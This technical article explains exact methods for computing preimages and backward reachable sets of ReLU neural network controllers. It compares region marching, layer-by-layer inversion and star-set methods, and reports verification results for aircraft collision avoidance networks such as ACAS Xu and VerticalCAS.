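### Adding the backward computation

Each time the walk reaches a region, the program can apply the one-step formula, which takes one preimage and one intersection. In the example's first region, u = −2p, so the next state is (v, v − 2p). For the target |p| ≤ 1, |v| ≤ 1, this region's piece of the backward reachable set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0, −1).

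In general, the walk can't skip regions whose pieces are empty, because the backward set may be disconnected and the only path between two of its parts may pass through such regions.

The walk doesn't have to visit every region if the network that describes the system's next state is a homeomorphism, meaning a continuous one-to-one and onto map whose inverse is also continuous. The preimage of a connected target is then connected, so the walk can start inside the backward set and continue only from regions that contribute a piece. Vincent and Schwager tried this on a network that models an oscillator, going ten steps backwards. The restricted walk explored 2,735 of the ten-step network's 33,946 regions. In the published article, they report a 15-fold speed-up.

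### Time and memory

For a network with N hidden neurons, processing each region requires solving at most about N linear programs, plus some matrix products. Most of the linear programs only confirm that an inequality is redundant. Gaines and Bi prove that, for almost all weights, a region has at most 2n neighbours on average, where n is the number of inputs, no matter how wide or deep the network is. With five inputs and 300 neurons, a region therefore has at most ten facets on average, and about 290 of its inequalities are redundant. A quick redundancy test, such as the bounding box, therefore saves a lot of computation.

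The time per region varies widely between networks. The unrestricted computation for the oscillator, whose network has two inputs and 400 neurons, took 16 minutes on a 2013 laptop, or about 0.03 seconds per region. Vincent and Schwager's largest example, the closed loop of an aircraft steered by camera, also has two inputs, but listing its 93,298 regions took 44 hours on a desktop computer, or about 1.7 seconds each. The main reason for the difference is probably the size of the combined network, since more neurons mean more and larger linear programs per region.

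Memory is less of a problem. Once the program has crossed all facets of a region, it can write the inequalities and the affine function to disk and keep only the pattern in memory, at one bit per neuron. For five million regions of a network with 64 neurons, the patterns take about 40 megabytes. Storing ten inequalities in five variables per region would take about 2.4 gigabytes in double precision. According to Vincent and Schwager, methods that process the network layer by layer have to hold all intermediate polyhedra and affine functions in memory until they finish.

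### Stopping early

Each piece is exact as soon as the program has computed it, so an interrupted run still leaves an inner approximation of the backward set. If the target is unsafe, one non-empty piece within the allowed starting states proves that the system can fail, and the program can stop there. In Vincent and Schwager's collision avoidance tests, the program found a violation in a hundredth of a second when one existed.

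To prove that a system is safe, the program has to visit every region in the domain, so being able to stop early doesn't help. In the same tests, marching was slower on the safe networks than the layer-by-layer method in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020).

How soon a search finds a failure depends on where it starts and the order in which it visits regions. In Gaines and Bi's largest complete enumerations, which average about five million regions, an estimated 71 crossings separate the two regions that are farthest apart. A failure only a few crossings away may still take a long time to find, because a search that handles patterns in the order it discovers them visits every nearer region first.

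Woods and colleagues use early stopping to explain why a controller made one decision rather than another. Their search starts from the region that contains the input and moves outwards until it finds a region where the network can make the other decision. It tests every pattern that differs from the input's pattern in one digit, then every pattern that differs in two, and so on. With 300 neurons, 44,850 patterns differ in two digits, and most of them usually belong to no region. Crossing only essential facets would avoid testing patterns that belong to no region.

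### Faster and parallel enumeration

Listing every region takes at least as long as writing the list, so newer methods try to process many regions at once or to handle other kinds of networks. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) groups the algorithms of Vincent and Schwager and of Gaines and Bi together because both move from a region to its neighbours. Vincent and Schwager consider their algorithm suitable for parallel computing, but they timed it on a single core. In a parallel version, processors would have to share the list of visited patterns, because two of them can reach the same region by different routes.

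*Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (Drammis, Berwick and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by making each on-off pattern of the first layer a separate task in a queue. A processor takes a task and uses one linear program to check whether any input in the bounded domain has that pattern. If one does, the processor goes through the neurons of the later layers one by one. It keeps a known point inside the current cell, so one side of each new boundary is certainly non-empty, and only the other side needs a linear program. If both sides are non-empty, the cell splits in two.

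Different tasks cannot produce the same region, so the processors do not need to compare results. The tasks differ widely in size, and Drammis and colleagues found it critical to hand them out one at a time as processors become free. In their experiments, running time grew linearly with the number of regions. They also fitted the formula exp(−0.64m), where m is the width of the widest layer, to the largest share of a layer's cells that falls within a single cell of the previous layer. For m = 16 this share is about one in 28,000, so a single large task should rarely delay the others.

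Their processors also save the regions from each task as they finish it, so an interrupted run leaves complete regions for part of the input space, much as an interrupted run of marching does. Vincent and Schwager's criticism that layer-by-layer methods produce nothing until the end does not apply to this method.

The main limitation for controllers is that Drammis and colleagues implemented only the case in which the first layer has no more neurons than the network has inputs, as with images of 784 pixels. In that case nearly all first-layer patterns occur, so trying each one wastes little computation. A typical controller has a handful of inputs and a much wider first layer, so most first-layer patterns are empty. For such networks they only sketch two algorithms, which use a different method for the first layer.

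*Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) extends enumeration to networks in which some connections skip one or more layers. This suits a closed loop because the term Ax can bypass the controller, so no extra neurons are needed to carry the state.

Gaines and Bi's experiments show how far complete enumeration gets as the number of inputs grows. They used breadth-first search, which handles patterns in the order they were found, and trained small networks on synthetic data. For networks with four hidden layers of 16 neurons, they listed an average of 624,000 regions with four inputs and 5.03 million with five. They also tried two networks with 128 hidden neurons. One predicts house prices from eight inputs, and the other is the final part of an image classifier and receives ten inputs from earlier layers. They stopped both searches after eight million regions,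 before either was complete.

Woods and colleagues give a more optimistic figure. They credit Yang, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability analysis of deep ReLU neural networks using facet-vertex incidence*, with a parallel algorithm that can feasibly find all regions of networks with thousands of neurons. They don't state the number of inputs or the running time, and the number of neurons alone is a poor guide to the difficulty. The search of the oscillator network, which has two inputs and 400 neurons, took minutes, but the search of the house-price network, which has eight inputs and 128 neurons, never finished.

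## How does inverting the network layer by layer work?

Inverting the network layer by layer is an older approach than marching and goes back to Maire's 1999 method. It starts with the polyhedron of wanted outputs, finds the values of the last hidden layer that lead to it, then the values of the layer before, and continues back to a set of inputs. Marching works entirely in the state space and produces the same set, but the intermediate steps and the amount of computation are different.

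### Four rules

Matoba and Fleuret (2020), in *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, build the whole computation from four rules:

- **Composition.** To invert several functions applied in a row, invert the last one first.
- **Union.** Invert each polyhedron of a union separately.
- **Affine layer.** If the layer computes y = Wx + b, the preimage of Hy ≤ h is HWx ≤ h − Hb.
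- **ReLU layer.** With n neurons, there are 2ⁿ ways to choose which inputs z are positive and which are negative. For each choice, the ReLU keeps the positive coordinates and sets the others to zero. The preimage therefore contains the z that have the chosen signs and satisfy Hz ≤ h after the columns of H that belong to negative coordinates have been replaced by zeros.

Only the ReLU rule increases the number of polyhedra. Matoba and Fleuret rewrite max pooling, leaky ReLUs and hard limits on the output as combinations of affine and ReLU layers, so the rules cover these too.

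Sorted by sign case, the ReLU preimage of Forets and Schilling's infinite band, 0 ≤ −0.46x₁ + 0.32x₂ ≤ 1, shows how different the cases can be:

| x₁ | x₂ | Condition after zeroing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 0 ≤ −0.46x₁ + 0.32x₂ ≤ 1 | the part of the band with x₁ > 0 |
| negative | positive | 0 ≤ 0.32x₂ ≤ 1 | a half-infinite strip of height 3.125 |
| positive | negative | 0 ≤ −0.46x₁ ≤ 1 | empty |
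| negative | negative | 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 1 | the whole quadrant |

The third case is empty because −0.46x₁ is negative whenever x₁ is positive. In the last case, the condition no longer contains a variable, so it holds on the whole quadrant. With non-strict inequalities, the third case would contain the half-line x₁ = 0, x₂ ≤ 0, but the quadrant already includes it.

Forets and Schilling use a shortcut for this last case, where the activation function is constant. Their program only checks whether the constant lies in the target, and keeps the whole sign case if it does or drops it if not. In the other cases, it takes the preimage of the target, then intersects it with the sign conditions. Maire's formula instead computes the image of each sign case, intersects that with the target, and maps the result back. With n neurons, the image of the all-negative case is a single point, which takes at least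 n + 1 inequalities to describe, although n inequalities are enough to describe the final answer.

Forets and Schilling give a bound of O(bᵏⁿ) polyhedra for a network with k layers of n neurons, whose activation function has b affine pieces. For ReLUs, b is 2 and the bound is 2ᵏⁿ, the number of conceivable activation patterns. *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2022) reports the same kind of growth, with a hidden layer of Nₖ neurons multiplying the number of systems of inequalities by 2 to the power Nₖ.

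Matoba and Fleuret conjecture that computing a preimage takes roughly as much computation as answering one yes-or-no question about the network. In the worst case, both computations grow exponentially with the number of neurons. However, a yes-or-no check can stop at the first violation, while computing a preimage requires finding all of its pieces.

### Hidden values that no state produces

The impossible sign cases often don't disappear early, because a polyhedron of hidden values can be non-empty even though no state produces any of those values. The bound therefore matters more than it would if they did.

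The two-layer controller from the marching example illustrates this. Its first layer computes z₁ = p, z₂ = p + 1 and z₃ = v, its second layer computes z₄ = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) + ReLU(z₃) − 1, and the control input is u = −ReLU(z₄). To find all states where u = 0, we can use the target u ≥ 0, since u is never positive.

At neuron 4, the constant case applies: if the neuron is off, u is zero, so the entire half-line z₄ ≤ 0 belongs to the preimage. If it is on, only z₄ = 0 qualifies, which the half-line already contains. The affine rule turns z₄ ≤ 0 into the condition that the three outputs of the first layer add up to at most 1. That leaves eight sign cases for the first layer:

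| Neurons 1, 2, 3 | States |
|---|---|
| 000 | p ≤ −1, v ≤ 0 |
| 001 | p ≤ −1, 0 ≤ v ≤ 1 |
| 010 | −1 ≤ p ≤ 0, v ≤ 0 |
| 011 | −1 ≤ p ≤ 0, v ≥ 0, p + v ≤ 0 |
| 100 and 101 | none |
| 110 | the half-line p = 0, v ≤ 0 |
| 111 | the origin |

The four cases with an interior are exactly the four regions in which marching found u = 0, and they contain the half-line and the origin. The cases 100 and 101 are empty because they would need p ≥ 0 and p ≤ −1 at once. Their constraints on z₁, z₂ and z₃ can be satisfied, since z₁ can be positive while z₂ is negative, until the last affine step adds the constraint z₂ = z₁ + 1.

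In a deeper network, an impossible case may not be ruled out for several layers, and it can split again at each one. Forets and Schilling report that in their experiments with many neurons per layer, listing all sign cases was infeasible and most of the sets were empty. They describe a search that requires less computation because it follows one set at a time and backtracks when it cannot continue.

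### Adding the plant

So far the target has been a set of control inputs. For a backward reachable set, the target contains next states, and x⁺ = Ax + Bπ(x) depends on the state both directly and through the network. Matoba and Fleuret have a rule for a very similar structure, the residual block, in which a layer's input is added to its output:

x ↦ W₂ReLU(W₁x) + x.

Let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. For a fixed D, the preimage of Hy ≤ h is

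H(W₂DW₁ + I)x ≤ h,

together with the sign conditions on W₁x. The identity matrix I represents the added input. Replacing I by the plant matrix A, and W₂ by BW₂, gives

H(A + BW₂DW₁)x ≤ h.

This is the one-step formula for a single region, with K = W₂DW₁, for a controller with one hidden layer and no constants. In the earlier one-neuron example, W₁ = (1, 1) and W₂ = −1, so K is (−1, −1) when the neuron is on, as before.

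If the controller has several hidden layers, we carry the state along and work with pairs (x, u), because the term Ax bypasses all of the layers. The target then becomes HAx + HBu ≤ h, a polyhedron of pairs. Each backward step changes only the second part of the pair, replacing u with the last hidden layer's values, then with those of the layer before, and so on until the second part is x itself. Adding the two sets of coefficients then gives inequalities in x alone. This creates no extra sign cases, unlike carrying the state through ReLU pairs, but the intermediate polyhedra have n more dimensions.

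### Going forwards and remembering the inputs

A forward method can find the same preimage if it records which inputs each of its sets came from. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2019), in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, do this with star sets. A star contains all points

c + Vα, where α satisfies Cα ≤ d.

The vector c is its centre, the columns of V are its directions, and the inequalities restrict the coefficients α. Initially, c = 0, V = I, and the inequalities describe the set X of states under study, so α is the state x.

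An affine layer y = Wx + b changes c to Wc + b and V to WV, and leaves the inequalities on α unchanged. At each neuron, the program checks whether the neuron's value can be both positive and negative on the star. If so, it splits the star in two and adds one inequality on α to each half. In the half where the neuron is off, it sets that neuron's coordinate to zero.

After the last layer, the inequalities on α in each star describe one region within X. The control input on that region is Vx + c, so V and c are the K and g of the one-step formula. Adding the rows H(A + BV)x ≤ h − HBc keeps exactly the states in the region that enter the target. Similarly, for a network on its own, Tran and colleagues prove that intersecting every output star with the unsafe set yields all inputs in X that lead to unsafe outputs.

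For the two-layer controller, with p and v both between −3 and 3, the first layer produces six stars. Neuron 4 splits two of them, which makes eight, one for each region. Neuron 2 is always on where p ≥ 0, so the program doesn't split there and never produces the impossible cases 100 and 101.

*Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* also stores subsets of the inputs, each with the affine function that applies to it, but represents each subset by a face lattice. A face lattice lists a polytope's corners, edges and higher-dimensional faces, and records which faces contain which. To check whether a neuron splits a polytope, the program computes which side of the neuron's boundary each corner lies on, without solving a linear program. The lists become long in higher dimensions. A five-dimensional cube has 243 faces, counting the cube itself, and a twelve-dimensional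 cube has 531,441.

With these representations, each step requires less computation, but the number of pieces stays the same. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) concludes that ExactReach, an earlier exact forward method, does not scale because the number of polytopes grows exponentially with each layer. Tran and colleagues' exact algorithm ran more than 70 times faster than an earlier polyhedron method but can still produce up to 2ᴺ stars for N neurons.

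A forward method can also list the regions without a target. *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* (2025) starts each region as the unit cube of inputs and adds the inequalities one layer at a time.

### Comparing the three orders of work

**Storage.** Vincent and Schwager criticize layer-by-layer methods for the memory they need, but this applies only to programs that finish one layer for all their sets before starting the next. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) follows one star to the output before returning to the stars split off on the way. Each neuron on the path leaves at most one star waiting, so there are never more than N waiting stars. Unlike marching, a forward search needs no list of visited patterns, because two branches always differ in the state of some neuron.

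The backward method can generate impossible sign cases, whereas marching only enters regions that exist and the forward method only splits a star if both halves contain inputs. The backward method's emptiness tests are also larger, because they have as many variables as the layer has neurons, while the linear programs for stars have only the inputs as variables. To check whether a split is needed, the forward method solves up to two linear programs per neuron and star. Bak and colleagues avoid many of these by keeping a sample point for each star, which proves that one sign occurs, and a simple outer bound on the star, which often determines the sign without a linear program.

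The backward method is the only one of the three that starts from the target, so it can sometimes finish after inverting only the last layer. In Forets and Schilling's parabola network, the output is 1.92y₁ + 1.01y₂ + 0.83y₃ + 0.33, where the y's are ReLU outputs and so never negative. The output is therefore at least 0.33, and the method can tell that the preimage of all outputs at or below zero is empty without inverting the earlier layers. The forward method uses the target only at the end. For example, on one collision avoidance network, the face-lattice program computed 45,606 output sets to find unsafe inputs that form a union of 104 polytopes.

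Starting from the target doesn't always help. Bak and colleagues mention a safety property that fails only if a certain output exceeds 1500, although on one of the networks that output always stays below 1. Forward enumeration still explores every path. A backward run without further information could not rule out a violation at the last layer either, because large enough hidden values could push the output above 1500 if at least one weight is positive. Ruling it out requires the limits on the inputs, which the backward run applies last.

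Rough bounds from a forward pass make it possible to apply those limits earlier, since discarding hidden values outside the bounds loses no states. Forets and Schilling repeated an experiment by Thrun that passes intervals forwards and backwards through a small sigmoid network. In one case the intervals became empty after the first round, which proved that the input and output constraints were incompatible. But intervals treat each neuron separately, so they would not rule out cases 100 and 101 above.

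Vincent and Schwager also criticize layer-by-layer methods for producing no result until they finish. For example, in their timings the face-lattice method took 6.66 seconds to find a violation that marching found in 0.01 seconds. On one of the safe networks, however, the face-lattice method was faster, taking 9.35 seconds compared with 19.72 for marching.

Here too, the order in which a program handles its sets matters more than whether it works layer by layer. Bak and colleagues' program solved about 90 of 180 collision avoidance tests, with a limit of ten minutes each, when it worked through the layers in turn, and about 120 when it followed one path at a time. The gain came mainly from unsafe networks, and the two orders took similar time on safe ones. If someone stops the path-by-path version early, the pieces it has completed are exact, as with marching. The same is true of a backward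 search that follows one branch at a time, but a branch that has not yet reached the input layer gives only a set of hidden values, not a set of states.

Marching and the forward method can both use one list of regions for several targets. For the collision avoidance network with 45,606 output sets, the face-lattice program took 92 seconds to compute the sets and check one property, then 0.64 seconds to check another property on the same inputs. This reuse gives both methods an advantage over the backward method when there are several time steps, because the backward method has to go through the layers again for each polyhedron found in the previous step.

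## What has been computed for aircraft collision avoidance networks?

Aircraft collision avoidance networks are a common test case for exact methods because they are small, their inputs have a clear physical meaning, and a wrong output can cause a collision. Three exact computations on such networks are easy to confuse, but they used networks of different sizes, with 16, 21 and 300 hidden neurons. All three examine a single decision of the network, so they do not establish whether two aircraft will collide, which depends on many successive decisions and on how the aircraft move between them.

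### The networks

ACAS X is a family of collision avoidance systems. Its designers used dynamic programming to score every possible advisory in many encounters, and stored the scores in a table. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) explain that the table is hard to fit in the memory of certified avionics hardware, and that neural networks can approximate it in about a thousandth of the space.

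The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no manoeuvre needed), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes the 45 networks that approximate its table, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network's inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the two speeds. Its outputs are five scores, and the system gives the advisory with the best score.

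Because parts of ACAS X are not public, Julian and Kochenderfer built two smaller systems for research. HorizontalCAS advises turns, and VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents.

| System | Networks | Inputs | Hidden layers | Advisories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 45 | 5 | 6 of 50 neurons | 5 |
| HorizontalCAS | 40 | 3 | 5 of 25 neurons | 5 |
| VerticalCAS | 9 | 3 | 5 of 25 neurons | 9 |

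Other researchers have trained their own versions, so networks with the same name can differ in size. For example, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes VerticalCAS networks with four inputs, including the intruder's climb rate, which Julian and Kochenderfer removed. Two of the experiments below use VerticalCAS networks with a single layer of 21 neurons and with five layers of 20.

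Julian and Kochenderfer's networks gave the same advisory as their tables 94.9% of the time for VerticalCAS and 97.9% for HorizontalCAS. Because the two sometimes differ, showing that a table is safe does not show that its network is safe.

### From an advisory to the aircraft's motion

Advisory i has the highest score when yᵢ ≥ yⱼ for every other advisory j. These inequalities define a polyhedron of outputs, so any of the exact methods can compute the inputs that lead to advisory i in a single decision.

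A closed loop also needs the aircraft's motion. In VerticalCAS, let h be the intruder's altitude relative to the aircraft that carries the system, v that aircraft's climb rate, a its acceleration, and τ the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. If the intruder flies level, one second of flight gives

h⁺ = h − v − a/2, v⁺ = v + a, τ⁺ = τ − 1.

This is affine for a fixed acceleration, but the acceleration jumps when the advisory changes, so the closed loop is not continuous.

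The backward step still works if each advisory fixes one acceleration. Suppose the unsafe states are those with |h| ≤ 100 feet at τ = 0, and the nominal acceleration is 12.2 feet per second squared, upwards for a climb and downwards for a descent. One second earlier, a climb leads to an unsafe state if −93.9 ≤ h − v ≤ 106.1, and a descent does if −106.1 ≤ h − v ≤ 93.9. The backward set contains the states in the first range where the network advises a climb, the states in the second range where it advises a descent, and the corresponding states for the other advisories. Computing more steps requires a separate set for each previous advisory, because that advisory determines which network runs next.

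Real advisories allow a range of accelerations, so a state can have several successors, as it can under a disturbance.

Horizontal motion is not linear because the intruder's next position depends on sines and cosines of its heading. A polyhedron of unsafe positions therefore generally has a backward set with curved sides. Bak and Tran avoid this by using the aircraft's positions and velocity vectors as the state, which makes one second of motion linear for a fixed turn rate. But the networks take distances and angles as inputs, and computing these from this state requires square roots and arctangents. The exact theory for linear plants therefore does not apply to the closed loop with either choice of state.

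### The grid method

Julian and Kochenderfer prove safety without computing any exact set. They divide the state space into cells and use a verification program called ReluVal to find every advisory that a network could give somewhere in each cell. They assume each of those advisories could occur anywhere in the cell, bound the states that could follow one second later, and mark every cell that overlaps those bounds. Starting from the cells where an encounter can begin, they repeat this until the marked cells stop changing or include a near collision, which they define as a separation of less than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

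The analysis of VerticalCAS with a level intruder used 653,600 cells. ReluVal answered 52.5 million queries in 5.54 processor-hours, and the results showed that no near collision can occur. The proof held when accelerations could deviate from nominal values by up to 5 feet per second squared, but failed at 6. It also failed if the pilot could take three seconds to respond, because the networks kept reversing their advice. Blocking any second reversal restored the proof.

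The analysis of HorizontalCAS took 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion queries and 227 processor-hours, with both aircraft at fixed speeds. It proved that the aircraft stay at least 1,046 feet apart if they follow the nominal turn rates exactly. The proof failed when the turn rates were allowed to vary slightly from nominal, and Julian and Kochenderfer then retrained the networks to alert more readily.

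These are guarantees for the closed loop. Since the marked cells can include states the aircraft cannot reach, a proof may fail even when the system is safe.

Matoba and Fleuret measured one source of this excess. If a decision boundary passes through a cell, the method allows at least two advisories everywhere in that cell, although the network gives only one at each point away from the boundary. They divided the two position coordinates and the approach angle into equal parts and counted the cells whose eight corners do not all receive the same advisory:

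| Divisions per axis | Share of cells |
|---|---|
| 40 | 5.1% |
| 80 | 2.5% |
| 120 | 1.7% |
| 160 | 1.3% |
| 200 | 1.0% |

The true share is at least this large, since a boundary can also cut through a cell without separating its corners. The figures are close to 2/g, where g is the number of divisions per axis. This is expected for a surface, which passes through a number of cells proportional to g² out of g³. At that rate, reducing the share to 0.1% would require about 2,000 divisions per axis, or 8 billion cells.

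Matoba and Fleuret argue that the error can never become negligible and that it accumulates over time, because each wrongly included state leads to more such states. But the share of the total volume is a rough measure of the harm, because Julian and Kochenderfer use smaller cells where the aircraft are close to each other, and an extra advisory matters only if it leads towards a collision. Julian and Kochenderfer's proofs succeeded despite the error.

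### Replacing the cells with preimages

Matoba and Fleuret's alternative loops over advisories instead of cells. It first computes the exact preimage Ξᵢ of each advisory i. If Rₜ is the set of states that the aircraft can be in after t steps, the next set is

Rₜ₊₁ = the union over i of Ψᵢ(Ξᵢ ∩ Rₜ),

where Ψᵢ maps a set of states to all states that can follow under advisory i. The preimages end exactly at the decision boundaries, so no state receives a wrong advisory.

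This algorithm runs forwards from the start of an encounter. It is exact only if Ψᵢ is exact, which Matoba and Fleuret assume. Julian and Kochenderfer had to bound the horizontal motion with boxes and then round each box outwards to whole cells. Preimages remove the error at the decision boundaries, but not the errors from the boxes and the rounding. Matoba and Fleuret do not report running the multi-step algorithm.

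The comparison of computation time is also unfinished. The grid method needs a verification query for every reachable cell and advisory, while the new algorithm needs one preimage per advisory. If a preimage takes about as long as a query, the new algorithm is far faster, but this remains a conjecture. The worst-case analysis also assumes that a query about a tiny cell takes as long as one about the whole state space. ReluVal's queries took about 0.4 milliseconds each for VerticalCAS and 0.06 milliseconds for HorizontalCAS, probably because most neurons cannot switch within a small cell. To match the grid method's processor time, an exact program would have to compute the preimages of all advisories in about 37 minutes per VerticalCAS network, or 5.7 hours per HorizontalCAS network.

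Matoba and Fleuret computed the exact preimages of five advisories for a network with one hidden layer of 16 neurons. They fixed the approach angle so that the intruder flies at right angles to the other aircraft. A fixed input only adds a constant to each neuron, so two inputs remain. Each neuron then defines a line in the input plane, and 16 lines divide a plane into at most 137 regions, so this computation is very small compared with one for a 300-neuron ACAS Xu network.

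The map replaces a plot that Julian and Kochenderfer made by evaluating their network on a fine grid of points. Such a plot can miss features that lie between the points, but the exact preimage includes them. This matters because networks can produce patterns that are not in the table, such as the islands of "strong right" inside an area of "weak right" in one of Julian and Kochenderfer's plots. Matoba and Fleuret note that a pilot could be told to turn hard, then gently, then hard again while the danger was decreasing.

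The 16-neuron network still agrees with the table about 96% of the time. Matoba and Fleuret trained it to predict the best advisory directly instead of all five scores, and used the left-right symmetry of encounters to halve the training data. With 24 neurons in one layer they exceeded 97%, close to the accuracy of Julian and Kochenderfer's 125-neuron networks. Exact results may therefore be easier to get by choosing a smaller network than by developing a faster algorithm. However, predicting only the advisory loses the scores, which systems like ACAS X combine to choose an advisory when there are several intruders.

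### One property of the full-size networks

Vincent and Schwager worked with the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks. They tested Property 3, which requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The target is the polyhedron of outputs in which that advisory has the best score, and the property holds if no input in a given box leads to the target. They reported results for four of the 45 networks, with every program running on a single processor core:

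| Network | Property 3 | Marching | Face lattices | Reluplex | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₁,₇ | violated | 0.01 s | 6.66 s | 2.15 s | 0.70 s |
| N₁,₈ | violated | 0.01 s | 5.45 s | 4.32 s | 1.49 s |
| N₃,₈ | holds | 19.72 s | 9.35 s | 231.28 s | 40.13 s |
| N₅,₆ | holds | 31.92 s | 17.28 s | 366.39 s | 54.07 s |

Reluplex and Marabou are verification programs that only decide whether a violation exists.

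On the two networks that violate the property, marching was more than 500 times faster than face lattices because it can stop at the first unsafe region. It can examine only a few regions in a hundredth of a second, so the violations must lie very close to where the search began. These times measure how quickly marching finds one unsafe region, not how long it would take to compute the entire unsafe set.

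Stopping early does not save time on the networks that satisfy the property. There, face lattices took about half as long as marching, probably because they avoid the linear programs that marching solves. Marching was still about 12 times faster than Reluplex and up to twice as fast as Marabou on these networks.

All these times depend on the small input box. The full input range of ACAS Xu includes distances up to 60,760 feet, every bearing and heading, and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second, while Property 3 concerns only intruders that are nearly straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. With five inputs, a box that spans a tenth of each range contains 1/100,000 of the total volume. Vincent and Schwager mention that networks with a few hundred neurons can have 100,000 to a million regions inside a single input set, so the 20 or 32 seconds is not the time for an ACAS Xu network over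 its full input range.

In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) describe a program that also moves from region to region across facets, but processes separate branches in parallel without a shared queue. They report that it enumerates regions over 150 times faster than competing tools, so the marching times in the table are probably no longer the best that exact enumeration can achieve.

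It is still hard to measure how often a full-size network violates a property. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) tests Property 2, another rule about the "clear of conflict" advisory, and computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation. A branch-and-bound method included for comparison ran out of time on every ACAS Xu network tested. If all inputs were equally likely, one could compute the probability directly from the volume of an exact preimage.

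### Exact and approximate preimages for VerticalCAS

*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) compares Matoba and Fleuret's exact method with a faster approximation on nine VerticalCAS networks, each with one hidden layer of 21 neurons. The task was to compute the inputs for which each network outputs "clear of conflict". The relative altitude ranged from −8,000 to 8,000, the aircraft's own climb rate from −100 to 100, and the time to loss of horizontal separation from 0 to 40 seconds. The intruder's climb rate was fixed at 30.

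The method replaces the network's output with linear lower bounds that hold throughout a box of inputs. Wherever the bounds satisfy the target's inequalities, the true output does too, so each box yields one polytope that is guaranteed to lie inside the preimage. The program then splits the boxes where it estimates that the most preimage volume is still uncovered, and repeats until the polytopes cover enough of the preimage.

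| Average over nine networks | Exact | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Polytopes | 131 | 12 |
| Time | 6,363 s | 11.3 s |
| Share of the preimage covered | 100% | 91.0% |

The approximation was 564 times faster, and its polytopes do not overlap. The coverage figure is an estimate from random samples, and the program was set to stop at 90%. An inner approximation like this can prove that the network outputs "clear of conflict" where it should, but not that the network avoids that output where it would be dangerous.

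One such proof covered encounters in which "clear of conflict" is the correct advisory. In 5.6 seconds, the program found six polytopes showing that the network gives this advisory in at least 90.8% of that input volume. The polytopes are disjoint, so their volumes can be added to give a guaranteed lower bound rather than a sampling estimate.

The factor of 564 is due more to this particular program than to exact computation in general. The program took between 6,326 and 6,435 seconds on every collision avoidance network, although the number of polytopes ranged from 49 to 253. On a parking task with a 20-neuron network, it took about half as long. Both times work out to 3.03 milliseconds per conceivable activation pattern, with 2²¹ patterns for each collision avoidance network and 2²⁰ for the parking network. The program evidently tested every pattern, including the vast majority that no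 input can produce.

With the intruder's climb rate fixed, three inputs remain, and 21 planes divide three-dimensional space into at most 1,562 regions. Marching would visit only those regions, so it would finish in under a minute even at the 0.03 seconds per region that Vincent and Schwager needed for their 400-neuron oscillator network. The approximation would be only about four times faster on these small networks. Its main advantage is on larger networks, such as the controllers with 128 to 512 hidden neurons that Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska also tested and that the exact program could not handle.

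The journal version, *PREMAP* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), repeats the exact figures and adds outer approximations. The inner approximation now used 15 polytopes on average, took 10.8 seconds and covered 90.8% of the preimage. The outer approximation needed only one polytope on average, took one second and was 4.1% larger by volume than the exact preimage. A convex set can fit that closely only if the preimage is itself nearly convex, so most of the 131 exact pieces reflect places where neurons switch on or off rather than a complicated decision boundary.

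The "clear of conflict" region is an easy case, though. For a different advisory, the outer approximation of one network needed 191 polytopes and 108 seconds.

### Closed loops with exact steps

Bak and Tran searched backwards from collisions in a system controlled by the full-size ACAS Xu networks. To avoid enumerating the networks' polyhedral regions, they changed the system slightly, rounding the state to a grid point before a network runs. The network then gives the same advisory throughout each grid cell, like a large lookup table.

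The search starts from a small polytope of unsafe states and a turn advisory that might have led there. For a fixed turn rate, the motion is linear and invertible, so one matrix gives the exact set of states one second earlier. The program runs the networks on every grid point in that set and keeps the parts where the output is the assumed advisory. It repeats this until no states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. In the second case, a complete path from a normal start to a collision exists.

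Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. The search usually found a collision path in under a minute. When they then ran simulations from the starting states without rounding, the original system had near collisions too. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path.

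Bak and Tran proved the system with rounded inputs safe when the aircraft's own speed is restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof doesn't cover the original networks, which can give a different advisory between grid points. It would apply to an aircraft that rounded its inputs, and Bak and Tran suggest such rounding as a way to make certification easier.

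With the fixed speeds from the HorizontalCAS study, they proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in 60.6 seconds on a server with 128 virtual processors. That is at most 2.2 processor-hours, about a hundredth of the 227 that Julian and Kochenderfer used, even though the ACAS Xu networks are larger. However, Julian and Kochenderfer's proof covers the networks without rounding.

The backward search also found failures that random testing missed. In 150 million simulations of aircraft at the same altitude, no collision occurred with the ownship flying faster than 452.3 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 881.6 feet per second.

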